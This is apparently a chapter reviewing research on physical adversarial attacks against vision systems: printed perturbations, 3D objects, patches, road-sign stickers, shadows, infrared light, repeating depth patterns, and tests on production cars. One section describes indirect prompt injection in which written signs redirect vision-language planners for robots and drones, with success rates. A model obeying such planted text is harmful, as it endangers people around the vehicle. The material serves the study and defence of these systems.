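Kurakin and colleagues did not ask anyone to classify the printouts, so the claim that people would still read them correctly is based on how the pictures look. The claim is probably true, since the people tested by Veerabadran and colleagues made few errors at the same ε, although they viewed images on screens.

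Perhaps the experiment's most important limitation is that the attacker could alter the entire picture. In a printed photograph of a washing machine, the attack also changed the pixels of the wall and floor behind it. Someone attacking a real washing machine could alter its surface but could not control most of the background, which changes whenever the camera moves.

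## Laboratory experiments with objects, patches, light and written signs

Kurakin and colleagues photographed their printouts from roughly straight in front. A camera in a moving car records an approaching road sign at growing sizes, starting from a few pixels, and at changing angles, so an attacker who alters the sign has to fool the system in a long series of different images. In 2017 researchers disagreed about whether this was possible.

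### The argument that movement removes the danger

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) made the sceptical case in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They expected an adversarial change to work only over a narrow range of distances, because a camera has a fixed resolution and records a different pattern of pixels at each distance. A car approaching a stop sign also collects many frames, so errors in a few of them do no harm if the car acts on the majority.

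To test this, they altered 100 photographs of stop signs with three standard attacks on YOLO, a widely used object detector. They allowed much larger changes than Kurakin and colleagues had, setting ε to 51 for the fast gradient sign method. They then printed the altered signs on office paper and photographed them from two distances. The table shows how often YOLO detected the printed signs.

| Printed sign | From 0.5 metres | From 1.5 metres |
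|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative method | 29% | 27% |
| Smallest-change search of Szegedy and colleagues | 34% | 33% |

At half a metre, the iterative attack more than halved the detection rate. At 1.5 metres, YOLO detected the altered signs about as often as the originals. The test at 1.5 metres was weak because YOLO detected only 28% of the unaltered signs at that distance, but a successful attack would still have pushed the rate well below that.

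Greater distance does not always weaken the attack, though. The researchers also printed 30 signs with changes computed for a separate traffic-sign classifier and ran YOLO on photographs of them. The fast method lowered the detection rate from 67% to 47% at half a metre, and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. These changes formed coarser patterns, which a camera can still pick up from further away. Each change seems to work best at a particular distance, and an approaching car is at that distance only briefly.

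The team then attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it while a windscreen camera recorded two frames per second. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. It labelled one of them a sports ball in two frames and detected it correctly in the rest. The researchers attributed the two errors to low resolution and the detector's ordinary error rate.

These results are good evidence against the attacks of the time, but each of those attacks was computed for a single image, with no allowance for distance or angle. Lu and colleagues also conceded that their attack on the detector was inefficient because it lowered all of YOLO's outputs, including those unrelated to stop signs. They left open whether anyone could construct an example that works under most viewing conditions, and expected adversarial examples to have little practical impact if nobody could.

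### Averaging over viewpoints

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), a preprint from the same month, presented a method called *expectation over transformation* for constructing such examples. To fool the classifier, the attacker simulates the ways the object might appear on camera and looks for a change that works well on average over all of them.

Let x be the original image, x′ the altered one, and t a transformation drawn at random from a chosen set, for example a rotation by some angle together with some dimming and noise. The classifier receives t(x′), not x′ itself. The attacker looks for the x′ that maximises

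E[ log P(y_target | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ],

where E stands for the average over the transformations and y_target is the wrong label that she wants. The left-hand term is the average log-probability of that label. The right-hand term is the average visible difference between the altered and the original image after both have gone through the same transformation. The researchers measured d in a colour space where equal distances look roughly equal to people, and λ sets how heavily visible changes count. At every step, the program draws new transformations at random, computes the gradient through each of them, and moves x′ in the average direction.

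Averaging over views helps because effects that depend on one exact view tend to cancel out, while effects that most views share add up. Suppose an object has ten equally likely views. A fine pattern raises the log-probability of the target label by 4 in the front view but lowers it by 1 in each of the other nine. A coarse pattern raises it by 1 in every view. An attack computed for the front view alone produces the fine pattern, although its average effect over the ten views is −0.5. Expectation over transformation produces the coarse pattern, which has an average effect of +1.

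Using the logarithm of the probability also helps, because the search then gains most by raising the target label's probability in views where the attack still fails. A view in which that probability is 90% counts as −0.1 in the average, whereas one in which it is 0.1% counts as −6.9.

This requires the attacker to make a larger change. In the example, the coarse pattern has only a quarter of the fine pattern's effect in the front view. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally required a larger change. They also point out that some ranges are impossible, because no change can work under a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value. The change may also not work in views outside the simulated range.

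### A turtle and a baseball

The same method works for solid objects if the attacker treats the surface colours as the image x and rendering the object as the transformation. For a fixed pose and lighting, each pixel is a weighted sum of the colours at points on the surface, plus the background. The program can therefore calculate the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the object's colours, and it repeats this calculation for many poses.

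Athalye and colleagues attacked Inception v3, the classifier that Kurakin and colleagues had used, and chose every target label at random. They began with 1,000 flat images and 200 simulated objects, then used a colour 3D printer to make a turtle meant to be classified as "rifle" and a baseball meant to be classified as "espresso". They took 100 photographs of each printed object while walking around it and moving it up and down.

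| Test | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label | Correct label without the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat images, simulated views | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% | 70.0% |
| Solid objects, simulated views | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% | 68.8% |
| Printed turtle, photographs | 82% | 16% | 2% | 100% |
| Printed baseball, photographs | 59% | 31% | 10% | 100% |

The printed objects performed well even though the simulation was crude. The printer reproduced colours poorly, and its errors differed from one print to the next. The researchers added random colour shifts to the simulated transformations rather than measuring these errors in detail, and the finished pattern still worked despite the real errors. The classifier also continued to label the turtle a "rifle" under very different lighting.

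When the classifier did not give the target label, it often gave a related one. After "rifle", its most common labels for the turtle were "revolver" and "holster", and it sometimes labelled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery". The pattern evidently activated features that several related categories share, rather than only exploiting a fault in the score for one label. This fits feature-based accounts of adversarial examples better than purely geometric ones.

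The experiment answered the question that Lu and colleagues had left open, but only for a classifier whose weights the attacker had. The classifier also had an easier task than a car's vision system, since it only had to label one object, not find it in a street. The researchers took the photographs from wherever they happened to stand, so the 82% is not an estimate for randomly chosen viewpoints. They report that people could still identify the originals, although some of the altered patterns were noticeable.

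### Glasses, patches and stickers

Athalye and colleagues still tried to keep the change faint. An attacker in the street or at an identity check doesn't need to, because people see odd glasses, stickers and graffiti every day and still recognize what they are looking at. The attacker can make a strong change in a small area, as long as people treat it as irrelevant.

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues applied this approach to face recognition in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), using patterns printed on eyeglass frames. The frames covered about 6.5% of the pixels in a picture of a face. To keep the pattern working when the wearer's head moved slightly, the researchers searched for one that worked across a set of photographs of the wearer. They also favoured colours their printer could reproduce, and smooth transitions between neighbouring pixels.

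Three of the researchers wore the frames in front of a camera. A network trained to recognise ten people mistook one researcher, a man, for the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of the images. Another researcher tried to pass for a particular actor and succeeded in only about 16%, so success depended heavily on the wearer and the target. Athalye and colleagues note that all the pictures were frontal portraits, so the frames had to work under much less variation than the turtle. The team later used a neural network to design the frames, and *Adversarial Generative Nets* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018) reports attacks that improve on the earlier ones.

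Frames fitted to one face work only for that person. Brown, Mané and colleagues removed this restriction in *Adversarial Patch* (2017) by designing a small printed patch that works in almost any scene. They used expectation over transformation, averaging over many photographs and over the patch's position, size and angle, and set no limit on how far the pixel values inside the patch could change. In their best-known demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they placed the patch on the table, the classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

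The banana was still visible, but the classifier could give only one answer, and the patch supplied stronger evidence for "toaster" than the fruit did for "banana". This complicates the comparison with people, because a photograph of a banana next to a picture of something like a toaster has two defensible labels. People asked to name the objects on the table could mention both, whereas softmax divides 100% among the possible labels. The high confidence is still a mistake, since nobody would be 99% sure that the photograph showed a toaster and not a banana.

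Road signs provide a cleaner test because a sign with something stuck on it is still the same sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) used photographs of a stop sign taken under different conditions to compute changes that would make a classifier misidentify it. They confined the changes to small areas that would look like ordinary vandalism. When they put black and white stickers on a real sign, their classifier labelled it as the intended wrong sign in 100% of the laboratory photographs and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

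In their argument about movement, Lu and colleagues expected a majority vote over the frames to correct occasional errors. A vote cannot help when 84.8% of the frames are wrong in the same way, and taking more frames would only make the wrong majority more certain.

Eykholt and colleagues had attacked a classifier that received a picture already cropped to the sign and resized. Lu and colleagues replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), testing signs from an early version of the sticker study, whose researchers had shared their data. YOLO and another common detector, Faster R-CNN, still recognised them as stop signs. Cropping and resizing remove much of the variation in distance and angle, so fooling a classifier on cropped pictures is weak evidence that the same signs would fool a detector, which also has to find the sign.

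The objection was correct for those signs but not in general. By the end of 2017, the group that raised it had published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, which describes a construction that fools both detectors, including with physical objects, though it requires large changes to the sign. An attack's success rate against a classifier that receives a cropped sign does not show how often it would fool a detector, let alone a complete car, which also has maps, other sensors and rules for combining frames.

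Drivers can see a sticker on a road sign, but they recognise it as a separate object and ignore it when they decide what the sign means. The limits of eyesight therefore cannot explain why the sticker does not mislead them, although Zhou and Firestone suggested that these limits may be the only reason people miss faint adversarial patterns. A classifier trained to give one label per image has no separate step for recognising and ignoring the sticker, and everything in the picture contributes to the same scores. The drawback for the attacker is that anyone who notices a strange object can also remove it.

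### Shadows and invisible light

Attacks that use light leave nothing on the object to remove. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) searched for shadow shapes that would make a classifier misread a road sign. In digital tests, the attack succeeded on 98.23% of signs from an American collection and 90.47% from a German one. They also cast real shadows and report that these caused misreadings more than 95% of the time when filmed with a moving camera.

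Kurakin and colleagues found that changing the brightness of a whole image hardly affects the classifier's answer. A shadow is different because it darkens only part of the sign and adds a new edge. People see shadows on objects constantly and usually recognise them as differences in lighting. The training photographs of road signs probably contain too few sharp shadows for a classifier to learn to do the same, which would make this partly a failure on out-of-distribution images.

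Some cameras also register infrared light, which people cannot see. In *Invisible Reflections* (2024), Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues misled sign-recognition systems by reflecting infrared laser light from road signs. They report success rates of up to 100% indoors and at least 80.5% outdoors with a moving vehicle.

The eye and the camera received different light in this attack, so it does not show a difference between human and machine recognition in the usual sense. A fair comparison would have people look at the camera's picture, where the infrared reflection shows up as a visible mark. They might well still read the sign correctly, as they do with stickers, but the attack's invisibility in the street is not evidence that they would. A camera with a filter that blocks infrared light would not record the mark, regardless of the classifier used.

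### Stripes and the measurement of depth

A vision system can also recognise an object correctly but misjudge its distance. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a study of stereo cameras, which estimate depth by comparing two pictures taken from slightly different positions. Sara Rampazzi, who also worked on the infrared experiments, led the study.

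A nearby object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one. If the cameras are a distance B apart, f is their focal length measured in pixels, and a point on the object shifts by s pixels, its distance is

Z = f·B / s.

Suppose the focal length f is 1,000 pixels and the distance B between the two cameras is 0.3 metres. A fence post that shifts by 20 pixels between the pictures is then 15 metres away. To measure the shift, the software has to find the same post in both pictures. If the fence has identical posts every 5 pixels, the software may match a post with its neighbour. It then measures a shift of 25 or 15 pixels and estimates the distance as 12 or 20 metres. Because the posts are identical, comparing the matched patches does not reveal the error.

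Rampazzi's team, working with two universities in Japan, found this weakness in several sensors, in conventional algorithms and in AI models. In a driving test, they projected a repeating pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The following vehicle's perception system estimated that part of the vehicle ahead was closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The pattern did not need to cover the whole scene.

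Since the conventional algorithms fail too, training data cannot be the basic cause. The two pictures are ambiguous where a pattern repeats. People can make the same mistake, and someone who stares at wallpaper with a regular pattern may see it float in front of or behind the wall. People usually recover because they can also judge distance from an object's familiar size, its position on the ground and how it appears to shift as they move. A system that relies mainly on stereo matching has fewer other cues to correct the mistake.

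Rampazzi stresses that the error can occur without an attacker, because ordinary fences and other regularly spaced objects have the same effect. To correct the matching, her team added software to conventional algorithms that recognises repeated patterns and prevents the system from choosing the wrong depth. They also modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. The team tested the defences in simulation and with a real vehicle at a closed test site. The university's account gives no error rates for the attack or the defences, and the study is due to appear at a computer security conference in November 2026. So far, the account establishes that the effect exists in several systems but not how often it would matter on a road.

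### Labels that follow the writing

A handwritten label can make CLIP misidentify an object, even though CLIP came closest to people in the 2021 comparison on distorted images. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) photographed an apple, which CLIP labelled correctly with about 86% confidence. When they stuck a label on the apple with the handwritten name of a music player, CLIP identified it as the music player with 99.7% confidence, although the apple looked the same.

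The researchers used only a pen and a piece of paper, with no gradient or special pattern, and called this a *typographic attack*. They had found units inside CLIP that respond to a photograph of a thing, a drawing of it and its written name. Such a unit helps the model recognise the same subject in very different pictures, but it also allows a written name to stand in for the object.

CLIP probably relies on written words because it was trained to match pictures with the text that appeared alongside them on the web. When a picture contains a word, such as a brand name on a package, the accompanying text often contains the same word, so reading it is one of the best ways to find the match. This shortcut fails when someone puts the wrong name on an object.

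People also read the label, and cannot easily avoid doing so, but they treat the word as something written on the apple. People and the model differ in how they combine what they read with what they see, much as they do with a sticker on a road sign. The fixed list of answers again makes the model look worse, because it could not answer "an apple with a misleading label" unless someone had put that on the list.

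### Signs that a model takes as commands

Engineers have begun to test vision-language models as planners for robots, drones and cars. The model receives a camera image and a question, such as what the vehicle should do next, and outputs an action. Text in the scene can change how the model labels an object, but the model may also treat the text as an instruction, even though a stranger wrote it, not the operator. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*.

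In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested how well written signs can redirect such systems. Their attacker cannot touch the vehicle or see the model's weights, but can send the model test images and knows its task and its operator's instructions. One program proposes short texts and learns from those that fail. Another then adjusts how the sign looks. As with the turtle, the goal is a sign that works across many images of a scene, since the attacker can't know exactly what the camera will capture.

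The study tested GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5, a smaller open model. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) gives success rates of 81.8% for driverless cars and 68.1% for drone landing. The driving test used photographs from a public collection of street scenes, with the signs added by computer, and the drone test used images from a simulator, so neither figure comes from a physical trial. The paper's introduction also gives 68.1%, but its detailed results give 72.8% for GPT-4o.

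The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted, with and without a sign. The first three rows cover images that the search had not used to design the sign. Only the last two rows involve printed signs and a real camera.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, street photographs with digital signs | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
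| Drone landing, simulated images | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone search for a police car, simulated images | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Small robot car, printed sign, first position | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small robot car, printed sign, second position | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The columns without a sign provide the baseline for the others. InternVL2.5 gave the unsafe driving answer in a third of cases with no attack, so the sign added only 18 percentage points, and the reported spread of each figure is about 15 points either way. For GPT-4o, the better model, the effect is clear in every row, so it was easier to redirect. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's superior reading, which is plausible, since a sign cannot influence a model that fails to read it.

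In the physical trial, a second small vehicle blocked the robot car's path in a university corridor, so the right command was to stop. The researchers printed the signs and photographed the scene through the car's own camera, under good and poor lighting and with the obstacle in different places. The attack counted as successful when the model's command was to proceed. In the trials without an attack, they removed both the sign and whatever it was attached to. A sign with harmless text would have been a better control, because it would have separated the effect of the message from the effect of an extra object in the picture. Still, a blank sheet of paper is very unlikely to have raised GPT-4o's error rate from 4% to about 90%.

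In a further test, the model's answers steered a simulated drone throughout its flight. The drone landed on the safer of two roofs in every run without the sign, but went to the hazardous roof in 92% of runs with it. This test is more realistic than judging single images because the drone's view changes as it moves, but all the runs used the same two roofs and flight path.

Designing for many views helped here too. When the researchers fitted a sign to each drone image separately, success rose to 84.4% on those images but fell to 48.4% on new ones. The sign designed for many images achieved 71.4% on new images. Similarly, in the disagreement over moving viewpoints, attacks fitted to one image lost their effect as soon as the camera moved.

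A conventional adversarial patch succeeded much less often than the written signs. For the landing task, the researchers computed a patch with full access to the weights of LLaVA, another open vision-language model. A patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded 40% of the time. They did not report results for the written signs on LLaVA, so the two methods have not been compared on the same model. This was also a single attempt, and patches may have improved since.

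The wording of a sign mattered most to whether a model obeyed it, but its appearance also had a large effect. In the landing test with GPT-4o, poorly chosen text succeeded only 6.3% of the time, even after the program adjusted its appearance. Well-chosen text succeeded 25.5% of the time in a plain style and 72.8% after the program had adjusted its appearance as well. In one driving scene, a sign failed in one set of colours and worked in another, although the wording was the same and people could read both versions. Obedience to written commands therefore does not fully explain the failure, and some of it may resemble the older sensitivity to visual patterns. The researchers say that they do not yet understand why appearance matters so much.

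### What a person does with the same sign

In the robot trial, GPT-4o's written explanation described the vehicle in the car's path and noted that moving forward could cause a collision. The model still told the car to go ahead because the sign suggested that this was safe. The explanation may not reflect what produced the answer, but it shows that the model had detected the obstacle, which a person would have taken as a reason to ignore the sign.

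A human driver in the same position would also read the sign, but would understand only that somebody had put up a piece of paper with those words on it, and would not drive into the car in front. People routinely read instructions and separately judge whether the writer has any authority over them. A vision-language model receives the operator's question and the image as parts of one input, and nothing guarantees that it will distinguish between them.

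The search for a police car is a less convincing example of an error that people would not make. The attack put false lettering on a civilian car, and the model accepted it as a police car. People also recognise police cars largely by their markings, so a passer-by might make the same mistake, at least from a distance. This task had the highest success rate of the three simulated tasks, but it provides the least evidence of how people and machines differ.

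Telling a model to ignore all writing would not solve the problem, because drivers have to obey stop signs, handwritten boards and the signals of road workers they have never met. Burbano and colleagues point out that self-driving cars already have trouble with people directing traffic. Checking the identity of whoever gives an instruction works in a household but not on a public street. The researchers conclude that the system has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate, given the vehicle's location, surroundings and task. They used GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, both from 2024, without any training for driving or flying, so the percentages do not apply to newer models or to the systems in cars on sale.

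## Tests on production cars

A production car's object detector is one part of a larger system that also tracks objects over time, decides what to show the driver and, in some models, controls speed and steering. A detector error may therefore never change what the car does. For this reason, an earlier review cited in *PaniCar* (2025), a study of driver assistance and emergency-vehicle lights, doubted whether results on detectors alone apply to real cars.

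Many researchers still test attacks only on models. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), for example, tested its altered traffic signs on four recognition models, using A4 printouts much smaller than real signs. The few groups that have tested production cars measured different things, so it matters whether an attack changed the output of the car's neural network, the sign shown on the dashboard or the car's movement.

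### Tests on single cars in 2019 and 2020

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) examined a 2018 version of Tesla's driver-assistance software. The researchers first broke into the car's computer, which let them feed images directly to its networks and read the results. As with laboratory networks, a change that people could hardly see was enough to cause an error. It raised one network's score for rain from 0.01 to 0.82, far above the score of about 0.25 that the researchers judged enough to start the wipers.

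The researchers could not reproduce such a faint change in front of the camera, but they started the wipers with a picture on a television screen. Tesla replied that the screen had stood directly in front of the windscreen, a situation drivers would not face.

The results on lane markings were more serious. A few small stickers made the car detect a lane that did not exist and steer into the lane for oncoming traffic, based on camera images alone. Tencent Keen Security Lab could make the car miss a real marking only by altering the road so conspicuously that a driver would probably have noticed. The researchers concluded that lane recognition was robust in this respect, and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and covered markings.

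Tesla replied that a driver can override the system at any time and should always be ready to do so. The company had already fixed the main security hole used in the break-in, but it did not mention any change to lane recognition in its reply.

In February 2020 the security company McAfee published tests on a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, both with Mobileye cameras. Its researchers began with stickers designed to fool their own classifier, and these also fooled the Mobileye camera. They then removed stickers one by one and found that a single small mark was enough to make the camera read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The cruise control began to accelerate towards that speed until the driver braked. This happened only with the first version of the cruise-control function, and only when the driver switched it on in a particular way.

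Mobileye responded that such a change can fool human drivers too (Beene, 2020, *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*). A driver who only glimpses the sign might misread it, but McAfee found that many people who saw the sign did not notice the alteration, which suggests that they still read it as 35. A driver who did read 85 would also have reason to doubt it on a road where everyone else is driving at 35.

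When McAfee published its findings, Tesla and Mobileye had no plans to fix the older cameras, but Mobileye said that newer versions dealt with the problem. McAfee tried one 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera and could not fool it, but called its testing very limited. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, and its newest cars in 2020 did not seem to read traffic signs at all. Tesla's cars have since regained this function, so a result for one model year may not apply to the next.

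Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance system), used pictures of real things instead of adversarial patterns. A Tesla Model X braked for a projected image of a pedestrian, and it stopped in the middle of a road after a stop sign appeared for an eighth of a second in a digital billboard advertisement. The Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance device, announced road signs that were only projections. The paper's January 2020 version also reports that a projection made a car steer into the oncoming lane.

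The detector treated a flat image that looked like a pedestrian as a real person, an error people rarely make when they have time to look. To correct this, Nassi and colleagues built a program that uses an object's light, surroundings, surface and depth to determine whether it is real. It detected 99.4% of the phantoms in their tests and raised no false alarms. The researchers kept Tesla and Mobileye informed for months but do not report any change to the cars.

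### Thirty combinations on four car models

Each of these tests showed that a particular car could make an error, but not how common the weakness was. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) carried out the first larger comparison in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which they presented at a security conference in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. To protect the manufacturers, they named five models without revealing which four they had tested.

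Wang and colleagues tried to hide two kinds of sign from the cars, a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. They chose the three published hiding attacks that had worked on models other than the ones they were designed for. These came from Eykholt and colleagues in 2018, the group behind the original sticker experiment, from Zhao and colleagues in 2019, and from Jia and colleagues in 2022. None of the three groups had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks. On the original models, the rebuilt attacks worked about as well as the published ones or better, so poor copies are unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

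Nobody outside the companies has the weights of the cars' networks. The researchers therefore computed each attack on two substitute detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They tested three attacks from each substitute on five pairings of car and sign, which made 30 combinations, and drove past each altered sign three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before passing a stop sign but just after passing a speed limit sign.

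All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. The table shows how many of the six attack versions hid each altered sign, and whether the car remembered signs it had already detected.

| Car | Stop sign hidden | 25 mph sign hidden | Remembered signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0 of 6 | Not supported | No |
| C2 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | Not supported | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Not supported | 0 of 6 | Yes |

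Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect in any run. The other two hid the stop sign from car C2 in all three runs. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on other models.

The published success rates did not predict which attacks would work. Jia and colleagues had reported a success rate of 89.8% on other models and a success on one unnamed production car, but their attack failed on all four cars. The two attacks that worked on C2 came from papers reporting rates of 18.9% and 46.1%, so C2's stop-sign function was more vulnerable to them than the academic models had been.

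Three runs provide little evidence about any single combination, because an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight. Wang and colleagues point out that the two earlier groups to test attacks of this type on production cars had tried each attack only once. The tests by Wang's team took more than two hours per car, and the daylight would have changed during a longer series.

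They also estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four brands. It assumes that all of a brand's models use the same system, which is doubtful.

### How remembering a sign changes the odds

Wang and colleagues think one major reason for the low success rate is that many cars keep a detected sign in memory. To test this, they showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars behaved as though the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps a detection for three seconds at most, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position.

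If a car stores each sign it detects, an attack that hides a sign must work in every frame, but an attack that creates a false sign needs to work in only one. Lu and colleagues had instead expected the car to rely on what it detected in the majority of frames.

The researchers turned this into two measures of success over the whole approach to a sign. They divide the approach into m moments, each just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign. If the car can detect the sign from distance d, drives at speed v and needs time t to store it, then m = d/(v·t). Let f₁ to f_m be the attack's chances of success at each moment. Then

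chance of hiding a real sign = f₁ · f₂ · … · f_m,

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m).

As a simplified example, suppose a car's approach consists of 20 independent moments. An attack that hides a sign with 90% probability at each moment hides it throughout the approach with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An attack that creates a false sign with only 10% probability at each moment succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

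The result depends heavily on t, the time a car needs to store a sign, which manufacturers do not publish. The experiment showed only that one second is long enough. At 30 mph, a car covers the last 30 metres before a sign in 2.2 seconds. The 90% attack still hides the sign 79% of the time if t is one second, but only about 1% of the time if t is a twentieth of a second. The Tesla that stopped for a sign shown for an eighth of a second suggests that t is near the shorter of these times in at least one system. At an eighth of a second, there would be about 18 moments in the 2.2 seconds.

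Independence is a stronger assumption, because neighbouring moments share the same light and printed sign and nearly the same angle, so an attack that works at one will probably work at the next. If the result were the same at every moment of an approach, the 90% attack would hide the sign on 90% of approaches, and the 10% attack would create a false sign on only 10%. Real values should lie between these and the values for independent moments. In the runs on the cars, each combination either always worked or never did, which suggests that much of what determined the outcome stayed the same from one approach to the next.

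Wang and colleagues then applied their measure for hiding attacks to the three published attacks, using printed signs outdoors and detectors whose weights they had. They averaged the results over speeds from 25 to 35 mph and values of t up to one second.

| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success over the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% |
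| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% |

An attack with a high average success rate can still fail at some distances. The attack of Eykholt and colleagues succeeded in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where a car that stores the signs it detects would have registered this one. When the researchers tried the three attacks on six other detectors, the average success rate was 39.1% per frame and 12.6% over the car's whole approach. Attacks that create false signs score higher on the same measures. Zhao and colleagues' method for creating a false stop sign had an estimated success rate of 64.2% on other detectors, compared with 12.4% for their method of hiding a real one.

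The estimate of 12.6% is close enough to the 6.67% on real cars to make the explanation plausible, but the results from the four cars support it less well. The only car that any attack fooled was C2, which remembered signs, while no attack worked on C1, which did not. The scoring may explain part of this, because an attack counted as failed if the car displayed the stop sign at any time before passing it, whether or not the car had a long memory. The attacks may also have failed to transfer to the networks in these cars.

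The cars' low speed may also have made the attacks look weaker. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, which gave the system six times as many moments to detect the sign as it would have at 30 mph. By their formula, an attack with 90% success at each moment and a t of one second would hide the sign from 79% of cars passing at 30 mph but only 24% at 5 mph. The 6.67% therefore applies to slow driving in good light, and success on a road could be higher.

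### False signs from image generators

If remembering signs makes false signs easier to create, attacks that create them should work better on real cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of such attacks on two production cars from leading brands. The researchers used a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written descriptions, to design posters that look like advertising or street art but are recognized by a car as a traffic sign.

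One car displayed a speed limit of 5 km/h, and the other a warning of children crossing. The researchers drove past ten times in each scenario on a sunny afternoon, and the cars displayed the false sign in 97% of the runs. After each run, the researchers moved the car away and cleared its memory so that they would not count one success several times.

This is consistent with the calculated effect of cars remembering signs, but memory may not be the main cause. The false stop signs also transferred unusually well between ordinary detectors, with a success rate of about 90% per frame, and the researchers do not know why. The study covers two cars and two types of sign, and the 97% figure comes from a few dozen runs at most.

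Ma and colleagues also asked 121 people whether the images contained a real sign of that type. For the false signs, 21% said yes, compared with 90% for genuine ones. About a fifth of people therefore apparently made the car's mistake, at least when a question had suggested the sign to them. The researchers then showed 100 people generated stop signs without the word "stop". Only 19% of people recognised these as stop signs, while the detector did so in 82% of the images. People evidently relied on the word much more than the detector did.

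The defences that Ma and colleagues tried on a detector protected it from false signs only by making it worse at detecting real ones. One reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of real signs. Another preserved 97% of real detections, but the attack still succeeded 83% of the time.

### From a wrong sign to a wrong manoeuvre

Wang et al. and Ma et al. recorded what the cars displayed but not how they drove. Ma et al. studied driving in a simulator, where a car stopped for their false stop sign in all ten runs. It never stopped for the false signs from earlier attacks, because it recognised them too late to react. The result shows that a false sign can cause a stop, but not that either production car would have stopped, because the simulated car was not a model of either one.

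When a car fails to display a sign on its dashboard, the effect is limited as long as a driver is responsible for the car and can still read the real sign. A false sign has more effect if the car acts on it without the driver's confirmation, as the Teslas did in the tests by McAfee and by Nassi and colleagues. All the production cars in these tests were designed for an attentive driver, so the results do not apply directly to driverless taxis, which have other sensors and no driver to correct them.

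Maps could catch some errors, such as a reading of 85 mph where the map records a limit of 35, and Beene reported in 2020 that manufacturers were adding such maps. But a map does not include roadworks set up that morning, so a car that always trusted the map over its camera would ignore valid temporary signs. Maps cannot explain why the attacks failed in the tests by Wang and colleagues, because the signs were on the roof of a car park and no map shows them. Wang and colleagues found 13 brands that offer sign reading, and for 12 of them saw no evidence in websites or manuals that the system uses anything besides the camera.

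Other sensors help only if the software allows their readings to override the camera's. Radar cannot read a sign, but it can show that no solid object is standing on the road. The Tesla braked for a pedestrian that its radar and ultrasonic sensors did not detect. Nassi and colleagues believe it did so because its designers preferred an unnecessary stop to a collision.

That preference is reasonable. Suppose a camera misses 1% of pedestrians, radar misses 5%, and their misses are independent. A car that brakes when either sensor detects something misses 0.05% of pedestrians, while a car that waits for both to agree misses about 6%. However, braking when either sensor detects something also allows a projected image of a pedestrian to stop the car. Much like remembering signs over time, this rule makes it harder to hide an object from the car and easier to fake one.

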